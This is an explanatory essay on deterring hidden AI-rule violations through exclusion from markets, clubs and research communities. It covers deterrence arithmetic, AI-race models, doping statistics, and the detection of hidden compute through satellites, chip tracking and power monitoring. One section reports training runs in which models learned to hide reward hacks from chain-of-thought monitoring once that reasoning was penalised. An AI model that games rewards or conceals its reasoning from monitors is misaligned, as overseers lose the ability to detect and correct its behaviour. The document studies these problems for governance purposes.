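# Exclusion from markets, clubs and research communities as a penalty for hidden violations of AI rules

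## How exclusion enforces a rule, and which AI practices can be hidden

A group enforces a rule by exclusion when its members deny a violator the benefits of membership or cooperation, without using physical force. Countries may stop trading with one that breaks a treaty, and a scientific conference may refuse papers from a laboratory that faked its data. Exclusion is of interest for AI rules because AI companies operate across borders and there is no international police force to raid a data centre. Governments, suppliers and researchers can still withhold things the companies want, such as customers, chips, technical standards and collaborators. Whether that threat can deter a company depends a good deal on whether anyone would notice the breach, and much of what AI rules would govern happens on a company's own computers.

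### Law without police

The fullest account of exclusion as law enforcement is *Outcasting*, by the legal scholars Hathaway and Shapiro (2011). They call this kind of enforcement "outcasting" and show that the people who carry it out are often outside the body that made the rule. They use the idea to answer an old objection, that international law cannot be real law because nobody enforces it. They argue that the objectors have taken the modern state, with its police and prisons, as the only model of enforcement.

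Medieval Iceland had courts and a legislature but no army, sheriff or public prosecutor, so a person who had suffered a wrong had to sue. The penalty for a petty offence was a fine of three marks. A defendant who did not pay faced "lesser outlawry", which meant three years of banishment and the loss of property. A lesser outlaw who stayed in the country became a full outlaw, exiled for life and without legal protection. Ordinary Icelanders enforced these penalties, and anyone who sheltered an outlaw risked outlawry too. Exclusion was a serious threat on a harsh island where few people could survive alone. But some of the deterrence must have come from fear of death rather than exclusion, because anyone could kill a full outlaw with impunity and the successful prosecutor had a duty to do it.

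The World Trade Organization (WTO) is the clearer example of enforcement without force. As Hathaway and Shapiro described it in 2011, its adjudicators could find that a country had broken the trade rules, but the organisation imposed no penalty. Instead, it permitted the injured country to withdraw trade benefits from the offender, up to an approved amount.

In both systems a case began with a complaint from somebody who knew of the harm. The Icelandic plaintiff knew what a neighbour had done, and a government generally hears from its exporters when another country shuts them out. A company that skips a safety test has no such victim, at least until something goes wrong. Hathaway and Shapiro write in a footnote that where violations are hard to detect, exclusion will probably fail to produce compliance, but so will any other kind of enforcement. That is true but somewhat understates the problem,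 because police with a warrant can search a building, while the members of a club can do so only if the violator agreed to inspections when it joined.

### Losing a benefit, losing a reputation, being named

Commentators often say that a company will "pay a price" for breaking a rule without specifying the penalty. One possible penalty is the loss of a concrete benefit, such as when a supplier stops shipping chips or a standards committee takes away the company's vote. The loss can be partial. For example, a country that does not pay its dues to the World Health Organization may lose its vote in the organisation's assembly but remain a member.

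Reputational damage means that customers, officials or job applicants think worse of a company, but they decide whether to act on that opinion. Public naming is weaker still, because it is only a statement in a newspaper or on an official list. It may change nobody's opinion, and a changed opinion may not harm the company. Exclusion can also happen without public naming, since a supplier can drop a customer without telling anyone why.

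Hathaway and Shapiro count some shaming as outcasting. Their example is human rights bodies that question governments in public about their record, where the law provides for the embarrassment to induce compliance. But they treat shaming as a very small part of the subject, and a case from 2025 suggests why it is worth distinguishing from other outcasting. Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a model card, which describes a model's capabilities, limits and test results. Fortune (2025) reported this as an apparent breach of promises Google had made under a G7 code of conduct and again at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google later published a card, and Fortune then reported that an AI governance expert considered it meager and worrisome.

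Two articles had now named Google. The first may have sped up the document's release, and together they may have reduced goodwill toward the company. But both promises were voluntary and carried no penalty, so Google did not stand to lose a market, supplier or partner under their terms. The damage to its reputation was probably also reduced because Meta's card for its Llama 4 model was about as thin and drew similar criticism, and a customer who disapproved of one company could not easily find a better-behaved rival.

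### Clubs and their benefits

A club is a group of states, firms or researchers whose members share benefits that they can deny to outsiders. Exclusion is a penalty only if the violator values those benefits and the members can withhold them.

The value of a benefit depends on the violator's outside option, which is what it could still get elsewhere after exclusion. Burma was the extreme case when Hathaway and Shapiro wrote, because so many countries had already imposed sanctions on its military government that hardly any cooperation remained to withdraw. They also point out that exclusion becomes a harsher penalty as the club grows, because a larger group usually has more to offer and leaves fewer alternatives outside it.

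Maduro, a scholar of European Union law, disagreed with part of this in Opinio Juris' *Comment on Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro Outcasting*. He argues that exclusion has force because states already affect and need one another, which is also why cooperation is valuable. If Maduro is right, the founders of a club cannot create much leverage just by writing good membership rules. They can threaten a developer that depends on foreign chips and customers as soon as the club forms, but not one with its own chips and a large home market.

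Drafting does help with the other requirement, that members can deny a benefit to a violator. The ozone layer protects every country, including those that go on making the chemicals that destroy it, so nobody can punish a violator by withholding that protection. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on those chemicals, therefore added trade as a second benefit. Parties may trade the listed substances with one another but not with countries outside the treaty, and a party that breaks its obligations can lose its trading rights. Hathaway and Shapiro call this kind of penalty a cross-countermeasure, because the members withhold something different from what the violator withheld. Human rights treaties also need cross-countermeasures, because committing torture is not a sensible way to punish a country for it.

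AI safety rules are in that position too. A lower risk of a catastrophic accident benefits everyone, including violators, and rivals cannot punish a company for skipping its tests by skipping their own. They would have to withhold something else, such as chip sales, access to a market or places at a conference. Published research and openly released models cannot be withheld, because anybody can download them. A boycott also works without the target's cooperation, because its members only have to decline to sell to the target, buy from it or collaborate with it. By contrast, when port inspectors order an unsafe tanker to stay in harbour, the order works only if the crew obeys or somebody stops the ship by force.

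### Who can see what a developer does

A club can act only on what its members learn, and AI practices differ greatly in how far outsiders can observe them.

Some practices are visible in the released product. Anyone with access to a model can try to make it produce dangerous instructions, and anyone can check whether its developer has published the promised documents. Journalists could discover without an inside source that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card. But outsiders can see little of what happened before release. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the model had gone through "pre-release testing", and readers had only the company's word for it.

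Other practices leave physical traces. Training a very large model takes many chips, a building to house them and a lot of electricity, so the chip maker, the builders and the power company all know that a large project is under way. They can't tell from its size what the project is for, because the same machines can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and the two uses look alike from outside. No one could distinguish the physical traces of a small training run from those of a company's ordinary computing.

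Other practices are visible only to employees. A company can skip a test, or repeat it until the result looks good and publish only the last attempt. It can use a powerful new model internally for months before telling anyone outside that it exists. It can also train a model in a way that it has promised to avoid or that other researchers consider reckless.

Google provided an unusually well-measured example of this last kind in October 2026. Current AI models commonly write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking, where a model finds a shortcut that scores well without doing the task properly. Many safety researchers hold that a developer should never reward or punish a model for what it writes there. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that a developer who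 trains on evidence of misbehaviour teaches the model to hide that evidence. He was discussing an OpenAI paper that reported that models under enough of this pressure learn to conceal their intentions.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the two measures count roughly the same thing, the number of unmentioned hacks about quadrupled. In a comparable run where the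 penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause.

The run was too small for a power company to notice, and no part of it went into a released model, so no customer could have come across its effects. Outsiders know about it because Google chose to write it up, as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The claim that it happened "accidentally" also comes from Google. If Google had done the same thing on purpose in a flagship model, the main outward sign would have been fewer confessions in the chain of thought, which a reader could easily mistake for good behaviour.

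Sometimes the company does not know either. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the safety research organisation Redwood Research, discusses a technical error at Anthropic, another leading developer. The error exposed the reasoning of its Claude Mythos Preview model to the reward signal in about 8% of training episodes. It had also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, before anyone caught it, and Opus 4.6 had suffered a separate, much smaller error. Redwood thought that an audit of 100 random samples would probably have found the larger error. At a rate of 8%, the chance that 100 random samples contain no exposed episode is about one in 4,000. But only Anthropic had the samples. Here too the public learned of the problem from the company's own reports. Redwood criticised Anthropic's processes but praised the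 company for those reports.

Strictly speaking, neither case is a hidden violation, meaning a breach that outsiders cannot ordinarily see and that the violator does not disclose. Both companies disclosed what they had done, and the norm is informal. The two cases show that a practice safety researchers consider important can go on in a leading laboratory without outsiders knowing, but not how often this happens at companies that do not disclose it.

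A design decision inside an AI company can become public through the press as well as through disclosure, even before the model is released. At the start of September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), the technique lets a model work outside the step-by-step thinking of most reasoning models. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* relayed the worry that the written reasoning might become a less faithful record, although nobody had yet seen this happen with Astra.

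### From violation to penalty

Exclusion deters a hidden practice only if the developer thinks it likely that someone will find the violation and trace it to the right party. Finding a violation does not always reveal who committed it. Under the treaty on pollution from ships, port inspectors can check a tanker's hull and certificates, but the rules against discharging oil at sea have long been hard to enforce because officials who find a slick often cannot tell which ship left it.

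Next, somebody has to judge that what happened broke the rule. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in 2025 without a technical safety report, everybody could see that the report was missing, but OpenAI said it owed none because the model was "not a frontier model". Similarly, if a training error was accidental, the judge must decide whether carelessness counts as a violation.

The members must then impose the penalty, which hurts them too. Antigua won a WTO case against the United States over internet gambling, and an arbitrator allowed it to suspend obligations worth up to $21 million a year. Antigua had not done so when Hathaway and Shapiro wrote, and they thought this was probably because it had far more to lose than to gain from a quarrel with its main supplier.

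Last, the violator has to lose more from exclusion than it gained from the violation. For an AI developer, the gain might be a few weeks saved on testing or a stronger model than its rivals have. A developer that expects to escape notice most of the time will discount the penalty, so the loss must exceed the gain by more when detection is less likely.

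## When the threat of exclusion deters a violation that may never be found

Suppose a developer would gain G by breaking a rule and lose L if the club excluded it, with both measured in the same units. The detection probability, p, is the chance that someone finds the violation and traces it to the developer. Assume for now that the club excludes every violator it identifies and never accuses an innocent party, and that the developer chooses the option with the better average outcome.

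### Whether the violator keeps its gain

A violator sometimes has to give up what it gained. A company that sold an untested product in the club's market, for instance, might have to withdraw the product and hand back the revenue. It then gains G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p. Breaking the rule does not pay if pL ≥ (1 − p)G, which rearranges to

p ≥ G / (G + L).

A laboratory that used a forbidden training method is in a different position. It still has the trained model after the club finds out, and its staff still know how they made it. It gains G either way, so the threat deters it only if pL ≥ G, or

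p ≥ G / L.

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, the club needs a detection probability of 25% if the violator forfeits its gain and 33% if it keeps it. The difference is much larger when exclusion is a mild penalty. If the developer has a good outside option and loses only 8 from exclusion, the club needs a detection probability of 56% when the developer forfeits its gain. When the developer keeps its gain, the formula gives 125%, so no detection probability is high enough, and even a developer certain of exclusion would come out 2 ahead.

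A violator keeps many of the gains from breaking AI rules even after being caught. A club could demand that a company delete a model, but it would have to check that no copy remained, and the company could not give back three weeks it had saved on testing.

In these formulas, p is the developer's own estimate of the probability of detection, so an inspection method it has never heard of does not deter it. If members exclude only half of the violators they identify, the detection probability needed for deterrence doubles to 67% in the example where the loss is 30 and the violator keeps its gain. Self-reporting makes detection certain, so a violator has no reason to do it unless the club offers leniency.

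### False accusations

Now let q be the probability that the club excludes a developer that complied. Compliance is no longer free, because an honest developer expects to lose qL. A violator that keeps its gain expects G − pL. The developer therefore complies only if

(p − q)L ≥ G.

With a gain of 10 from violating and a loss of 30 from exclusion, a 5% risk of false accusation raises the detection probability needed to deter a violation from 33% to 38%.

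A club cannot get around this by convicting on weaker evidence if that also catches more innocent developers. Suppose it loosens its standard of proof, so that p rises from 40% to 50% and q from 5% to 15%. The gap stays at 35 percentage points, so the threat deters no better than before, but an honest member's expected loss triples from 1.5 to 4.5. Harsher penalties also increase that loss. The smallest penalty that works is G/(p − q), which gives an honest member an expected loss of qG/(p − q). If p is 40% and q is 10%, that is a third of what a violator stands to gain, and some honest companies might prefer not to join.

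Google's accidental training run shows why q could be large for AI rules. If an inspector treated a lack of confessed shortcuts as evidence of forbidden training, they would also accuse developers whose models actually took fewer shortcuts.

### Violations that continue, and exclusions that end

Many violations last for months or years. If a practice brings in g a year and the yearly rate of detection is h, then over a short period the developer weighs a gain of g against an expected loss of hL, both scaled to the length of the period. Deterrence needs

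hL ≥ g.

A violator goes undetected for 1/h years on average and gains g/h in that time, so the threat of exclusion deters the violation only if g/h is no more than the loss L. With a gain of 5 a year and a loss of 30, the detection rate h must be at least one-sixth a year, which means the club can take up to six years on average to find the violation.

Detection that slow is enough only because the gain stops when the club acts. A two-year project to build a model worth 10 is different if the developer will finish and keep the model whatever the club does. At the same detection rate, the chance of discovery within two years is 28%, so the expected loss is 8.5, which is less than the model is worth. Some proposed monitoring would be much faster. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) sizes inspections for a 95% chance of finding part of a hidden computing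 network within about two years, a rate of about 1.5 a year.

L also depends on how long the exclusion lasts. Suppose exclusion costs a company 5 a year, and the company values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's. Permanent exclusion then costs it 50 in today's terms, while three years of exclusion costs 5 + 4.5 + 4.05, or about 13.6. To deter a violation that gains the company 10, which it keeps even if caught, the club needs a detection probability of 20% with permanent exclusion and 74% with three-year exclusion.

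Making exclusion permanent adds much less deterrence when a company gives little weight to later years. If the company values each year at only 70% of the year before, perhaps because it expects the race to be over soon, it loses 16.7 from permanent exclusion and 11 from three-year exclusion. To deter the violation, the probability of detection must then be 60% with permanent exclusion and 91% with three-year exclusion. Permanent exclusion also does more harm if the club has accused the wrong company.

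### A race with a prize at the end

So far G, the gain from cutting corners, has been a fixed number, but it depends on what a company's rivals do. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models an AI race in which two companies compete over W rounds of development. In each round they share a market worth b, and whoever finishes the last round first wins a much larger prize, B. A safe company pays a cost c in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe company avoids that cost and moves at speed s > 1, but it risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. With some probability in each round, others also find out about its unsafe work and nobody uses its product, so it earns nothing in that round.

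Han and colleagues mostly set b at 4, c at 1 and s at 1.5. The companies share the market in proportion to their speeds, so an unsafe company competing with a safe one gets 60% of it, or 2.4. The safe company gets 1.6 and pays 1 for safety, leaving 0.6. If the unsafe company is exposed, the safe one takes the whole market. The table shows a company's average earnings in one round, before counting the prize and the risk of disaster, with no detection and with a 50% chance of detection.

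| Company's choice | Chance that unsafe work is found out | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0% | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 0% | 2.4 | 2 |
| Safe | 50% | 1 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe | 50% | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Without detection, unsafe work earns a company more whatever its rival does. With a 50% chance of detection, safe work is the better reply to an unsafe rival, because the safe company often gets the market to itself. Unsafe work is still slightly better against a safe rival, and stays better until the chance reaches 58%. The basic condition, G/(G + L), gives the same figure. Going unsafe against a safe rival raises a company's earnings from 1 to 2.4 if it isn't found out, a gain (G) of 1.4, and lowers them from 1 to 0 if it is, a loss (L) of 1. The threshold is therefore 1.4/2.4, or 58%.

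This result reverses when the prize is close. Take a race of 100 rounds for a prize of 10,000, with a 60% risk of disaster for a company that is always unsafe. Two safe companies split the prize and earn an average of 51 each per round. If one of them switches to unsafe work, it finishes after about 67 rounds and takes the whole prize, which is worth 150 per round. After allowing for disaster, it can expect about 60.5 per round with a 50% chance of being found out in each round, and still 60 if detection is certain every round. Detection costs it only the small sums it would have earned from products along the way, not the prize. If both companies are unsafe, they earn only about 31 each per round, less than if both had stayed safe.

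Han and colleagues derive the general result for a population of companies that tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. In a short race, safety is better for the companies as a group when the risk of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/s, or 33% at the usual speed s. But companies settle on safety by themselves only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Neither threshold depends on the chance that a violation is found. With five companies instead of two, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because a single unsafe company is enough to win the race.

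Detection matters a lot in a long race, where the prize is too distant to have much influence. Without detection, always working safely has the advantage over always working unsafely only if the risk of disaster exceeds 64%. If the chance of being found out in each round is 50%, safety has the advantage even with no risk of disaster. Han and colleagues also tried a longer penalty, in which a company that is found out loses its market share in later rounds too. This had the same effect as perfect monitoring in the long race but no effect in the short race.

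This result is discouraging for a club that can only close a product market to a developer that believes it is close to a decisive lead. But it follows from the assumption that an excluded developer can still win the prize. If exclusion could take the prize away, for example by cutting off the chips the developer needs to finish, the switch to unsafe work could become unprofitable. In the 100-round race above, a 16% chance of losing the prize through exclusion over the whole race would be enough.

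A later version of the model comes closer to that kind of exclusion. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), a safe company can slow an unsafe one down, for instance by refusing to collaborate with it, but this also slows the safe company. If the sanction slows both enough to stop the race entirely, and the prize is large, safe companies that impose it gain the advantage wherever safety is better for the group. The sanction also suppresses risk-taking where the risk of disaster is low and speed is beneficial in the model. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by limiting the sanction to companies that break a promise to be safe.

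In both versions, a company sees what its rival did in the previous round, so these versions address the costs of punishing but not hidden violations. All three also measure welfare by what the competing companies earn and leave out harm to the public, which is why the 2019 model can support less monitoring in some long races. That result should carry little weight for accidents that would mostly hurt people outside the companies.

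### How people behaved in an experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online to play a similar game. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company. Each round used the payoffs in the top half of the table, and unsafe work again moved a company forward 1.5 steps instead of 1. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The participant ahead at the end won 100 units, or 50 in a tie.

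The winner, or both players in a tie, then faced a risk of losing everything they had earned in the game. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe work, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The game had no inspector, and players could not hide unsafe work because each saw the other's choices after every round.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and the data supported neither. They expected participants to choose unsafe work less often under a 90% maximum risk than under 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected each person's attitude to risk, measured in a separate test, to predict their choices, and it did not. The first result fits poorly with the deterrence formulas. In a race of average length against an opponent who always works safely, a player who does the same earns 59 units. A player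 who always works unsafely earns about 49 on average at the 60% maximum and only 12 at the 90% maximum. Players who compared these payoffs should have found unsafe work much less tempting at 90%. Against an opponent who always works unsafely, however, both choices earn very little at 90%, so players who expected such an opponent had less reason to work safely.

The result in the title came from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han chose after seeing that their predictions had failed. The strongest predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. In their fullest statistical model, this raised the odds by a factor of about 1.8 for a participant who had just played safe in a level race. When both players had just chosen safety, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, and each step behind raised them correspondingly. But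 this effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the model left out the player's opening move. After a participant's own unsafe choice, the pattern weakened or reversed. The evidence that people copy a rival's unsafe choices is therefore stronger than the evidence that they fear falling behind.

The participants were online volunteers playing for small sums, and a company's board may calculate more carefully. But if companies behave at all similarly, a club that bases its penalty on the average member's gain from cheating will fail to deter a member that believes its rivals are cheating, which is hard to disprove when violations are hidden.

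### Reputation when nobody sees clearly

The formulas treat exclusion as a single decision by the club. In practice, each customer or collaborator may decide separately, based on what they have heard, whether to deal with a company.

In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), the economist Kandori studied communities whose members keep changing partners, so a cheat may never meet the same victim twice. Kandori proved that such a community can sustain cooperation even if members know nothing beyond their own experience. Contagion deters cheating, because somebody who has been cheated stops cooperating with everyone, their partners do the same, and the breakdown eventually reaches the original cheat. Kandori also proved that a community can achieve any outcome that benefits all its members if everyone carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and some system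 revises the labels according to conduct. This second result applies to a fairly restricted setting, with two groups whose members meet at random and all members of a group earning the same.

In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that exclusion is powerful in small groups whose members can observe one another accurately, while contagion can support cooperation in large groups with poor information. Contagion would be a crude way to enforce AI rules, since it punishes companies that did nothing wrong. Labels are much closer to what a club would want, but somebody has to know when to revise them. In Kandori's communities, the cheated partner knows what happened, but forbidden training has no such victim, so the developer keeps its good label.

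Misconduct may leave imperfect signs, such as odd test results or rumours from former staff. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) showed that under such conditions an undeserved good reputation cannot last for ever.

In the model, a long-lived player, here a company, deals with a succession of customers who each appear only once. The company is either committed, which means it is always careful, or ordinary, which means it does whatever is most profitable. In one example, a trusted company earns 2 if it is careful and 3 if it cuts corners, and customers want to trust it only if it is careful. Customers never see what the company does, but they see a public signal that is bad more often when it cuts corners.

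Suppose a careful company produces a bad signal 10% of the time and one that cuts corners does so 40% of the time. If customers are 99% sure that a company is committed to being careful, and assume that a company without that commitment would always cut corners, one bad signal lowers their confidence only to 96%, so cutting corners once does little harm to its reputation. If they had started at 50%, the same signal would have lowered their confidence to 20%. A company with an excellent reputation therefore has the most freedom to abuse it, but that reputation wears away as bad signals accumulate. Over 50 periods, a company that cuts corners would produce about 20 bad signals, compared with about five for a careful company.

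An ordinary company cannot escape this by always being careful. If customers expected that, they would attribute any bad signal to chance and their opinion would not change, so the company would have no reason to be careful. It must therefore be careless at least sometimes, and customers almost certainly learn its type from the signals in the end.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- Every signal can occur whatever the company does, so no single signal proves anything.
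- Over enough periods, the frequency of signals reveals how the company behaves.
- The company's type never changes.
- Being careful is not what an ordinary company would choose in a single dealing, and customers have one clear best response to a committed company.

The result would not hold if customers could observe conduct perfectly, because one lapse would expose the company and it could have good reason never to lapse. Cripps and colleagues also point out that reputations can last if the company's type changes from time to time, as it might under new management. Their theorem concerns the long run, and earlier work by Fudenberg and Levine had shown that a sufficiently patient company can still do very well from its reputation, averaged over its whole life.

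The second assumption fails if a violation leaves no trace. Customers then learn nothing, however long they wait, and a bad company can keep its good reputation. The theorem is therefore more relevant to practices that outsiders observe imperfectly than to those they cannot observe at all. For imperfectly observed practices, a club would be unwise to inspect members less because they have a long clean record, since that is when one more bad sign damages their reputation least.

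The same example also shows how much a company loses when observation is poor. Customers who know that they face an ordinary company can still induce it to be careful part of the time by withdrawing their trust after bad signals. With the invented numbers, a very patient company can average at most about 1.67, compared with 2 under perfect observation. The difference of one third equals the honest member's expected loss, qG/(p − q), where the gain G is 1, the detection probability p is 40% and the false accusation rate q is 10%.

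### A test of the arithmetic in athletics

Elite athletics has a large testing programme for doping, and athletes who fail a test face bans from competition. Unlike AI governance, it also has an estimate of how many people break the rule without being caught.

Ulrich, Pope and colleagues obtained that estimate at the 2011 World Championships in Daegu, South Korea, and published it in *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018). About 1,200 athletes answered on a tablet. They were to think of a person whose date of birth they knew. If the date fell in the first ten days of a month, they were to say whether that person was born in the first half of the year. Otherwise they were to say whether they had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. Only the athlete knew which question a "yes" answered. About a third of athletes should get the birthday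 question, and about half of those should say yes, so the researchers could estimate how many of the remaining answers were admissions.

Ulrich and colleagues estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the championships had doped in the past year (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 47.9%). According to the University of Tübingen, where Ulrich works, 0.5% of biological tests at the championships were positive.

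If the athletes tested were typical and every positive test was correct, a single test caught roughly one doper in 87. An athlete who fails a test generally forfeits the results, so the first formula applies, and the loss from a ban would have to be about 86 times the gain from doping. This exaggerates the difficulty, because athletes face more than one test a year and some will have stopped doping well before the championships. With ten independent tests a year, each equally likely to catch a doper, the yearly detection probability would be about 11%, and the loss would have to be about eight times the gain. At those odds, a ban might well deter an established champion, but probably not an athlete who would have no career without doping.

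The survey estimate is disputed, including by one of its own authors. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) reports results from another anonymous method used at the same championships. Athletes read five statements, one an admission of doping and the others about birthdays, and reported only how many were true. The resulting doping estimate was 21.2%, with an interval from 9.7% to 32.7%. Petróczi and colleagues also estimated that about 32% of athletes had not followed the instructions, and warned against assuming that the higher of two estimates must be closer to the truth.

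Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, replied that the counting method had failed a simple check. At the Pan-Arab Games later in 2011, it put the use of dietary supplements at 8.6%, whereas other studies of elite athletes find about 70%. They suggested that athletes lose count when adding up true statements in their heads. After allowing for this, they estimated from the same answers that the prevalence of doping at the World Championships was at least 36.7%. The supplement figure is a serious problem for the lower estimate. But the argument about deterrence holds under either estimate, since even the bottom of Petróczi's interval is about 19 times the share of positive tests.

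The threat of a ban may still have deterred some of the athletes surveyed. More than half had not doped, even by the higher estimate, and nobody knows how many would have done so without that threat. The survey also does not describe athletics today, as Ulrich and colleagues say, and more recent test results cannot show how common doping is now. Across all sports, 0.80% of the 288,865 samples analysed in 2023 contained evidence of a banned substance or method, according to Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. A figure that low could mean that few athletes dope or that the tests miss most of those who do. A club that counted only the AI violations it had found would face the same ambiguity.

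## How hidden AI violations come to light

The detection probability in the deterrence formula depends on what outsiders can find out. They might learn of a breach from satellite images, electricity data, chip records, an inspection, an employee or the developer itself. Three studies from 2026 estimate how well the physical methods work. All three cover methods that detect computing hardware or signs of training, which are useful for finding a large secret training run but offer little help in catching a company that skips a safety test on machines everyone knows about.

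### Satellites and chip records

A data centre turns almost all of its electricity into heat, so a large one needs cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably find facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a yardstick for AI computing power. A cluster that size fits into a fairly small building, and rows of tall cooling towers look out of place beside it. Smaller clusters are much harder to pick out because they need only the sort of cooling equipment that hospitals and hotels have.

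The 10-megawatt limit rests on one study, by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are too few to set the limit precisely, and intelligence agencies may have better images and methods than Clymer did. The limit also applies only if nobody is trying to hide the facility. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors could rule out a secret site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although they think the larger one would be difficult to hide.

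Sales records can reveal chips that satellites miss. Some stages of the supply chain depend on very few companies. Only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, three firms make high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the advanced processors. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

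Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but it is a very loose one. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in two years. If the missing chips are comparable to H100s, a million would be enough for about fifty such runs at once.

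An owner's name also doesn't show where the chips are. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of them, or about three million. The name may be enough for a club to start asking which companies could be breaking a rule on training, but an inspector needs to know the chips' location.

It would be easier to keep track of new chips than to find old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that today's technology could track every AI chip from the factory to a registered facility, even if the rules covered quite small clusters. Inspectors would then need to search for hidden chips mainly when a country joined the agreement, because new ones could not disappear afterwards. But they assess only technical feasibility, leaving out legal and commercial obstacles and the question of how the United States and China would check each other's work.

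### Electricity records and random inspections

Electricity data can reveal much smaller sites than satellites can. Parshall considers a cluster of 16 H100 chips, the smallest that would have to be registered under a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation. With its cooling, the cluster uses about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Most businesses use far less power when they are closed. In one sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a similarly constant load. A utility could flag a small cluster that had its own meter and send somebody to look.

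Utilities already search for hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s. The utility, BC Hydro, located the thieves by comparing the power flowing into each part of its network with the power recorded by customers' meters. Parshall estimates that there were some 4,000 growing sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts, and reports that BC Hydro cut the theft by more than 80%. This precedent is encouraging, but the same comparison would not reveal a computing company that pays for its electricity, because the meters would record all the power it used. An investigator would have to recognise the company from its pattern of use.

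Inspectors would have to visit sites at random where power data do not identify a cluster. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 sites in the United States could contain a 16-chip cluster that the data would not reveal. The table shows how many visits a year would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one part of a secret training run within two years.

| Size of the training run (arithmetic operations) | 16-chip clusters needed | Inspections a year |
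|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 |

The biggest runs take the fewest inspections to detect, because they occupy the most sites and inspectors have to find only one. For the smallest runs, inspectors would have to visit about a fifth of all the candidate sites over the two years. Even a run of 10²⁵ operations is significant, since the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that poses a systemic risk. For comparison, American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year. Parshall's three figures rise to about 40,000, 6,700 and 800 under the assumptions least favourable to the inspectors.

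These estimates cover only the American grid and assume that inspectors can trust the meter readings. A foreign government that was breaking the rule might not supply accurate readings. Parshall excludes sites that generate their own power off the grid. The table also assumes that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the cluster. If inspectors overlooked half of the clusters they visited, they would need about twice as many visits.

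Parshall justifies the 95% target with a version of the deterrence formula that assumes a violator forfeits its gain when caught. That is reasonable if inspectors arrive while the model is still in training and stop the work. If they found the site in the last month of training, the developer might already have a model worth keeping, and the threat of exclusion would have to outweigh that as well. Raising the chance of detection from 95% to 99% takes only about 40% more inspections, so a club that thinks the temptation is very strong could aim higher.

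### Recognising training from the power supply

After inspectors find a data centre, they still have to work out whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. A meter that takes rapid readings of the power supply may show which.

In most large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second. Their power use falls by around 30% during each pause, so the building's consumption rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Chips that serve customers have no common rhythm, because requests arrive at different times and need different amounts of work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that searches for the training rhythm and follows it as it speeds up or slows down.

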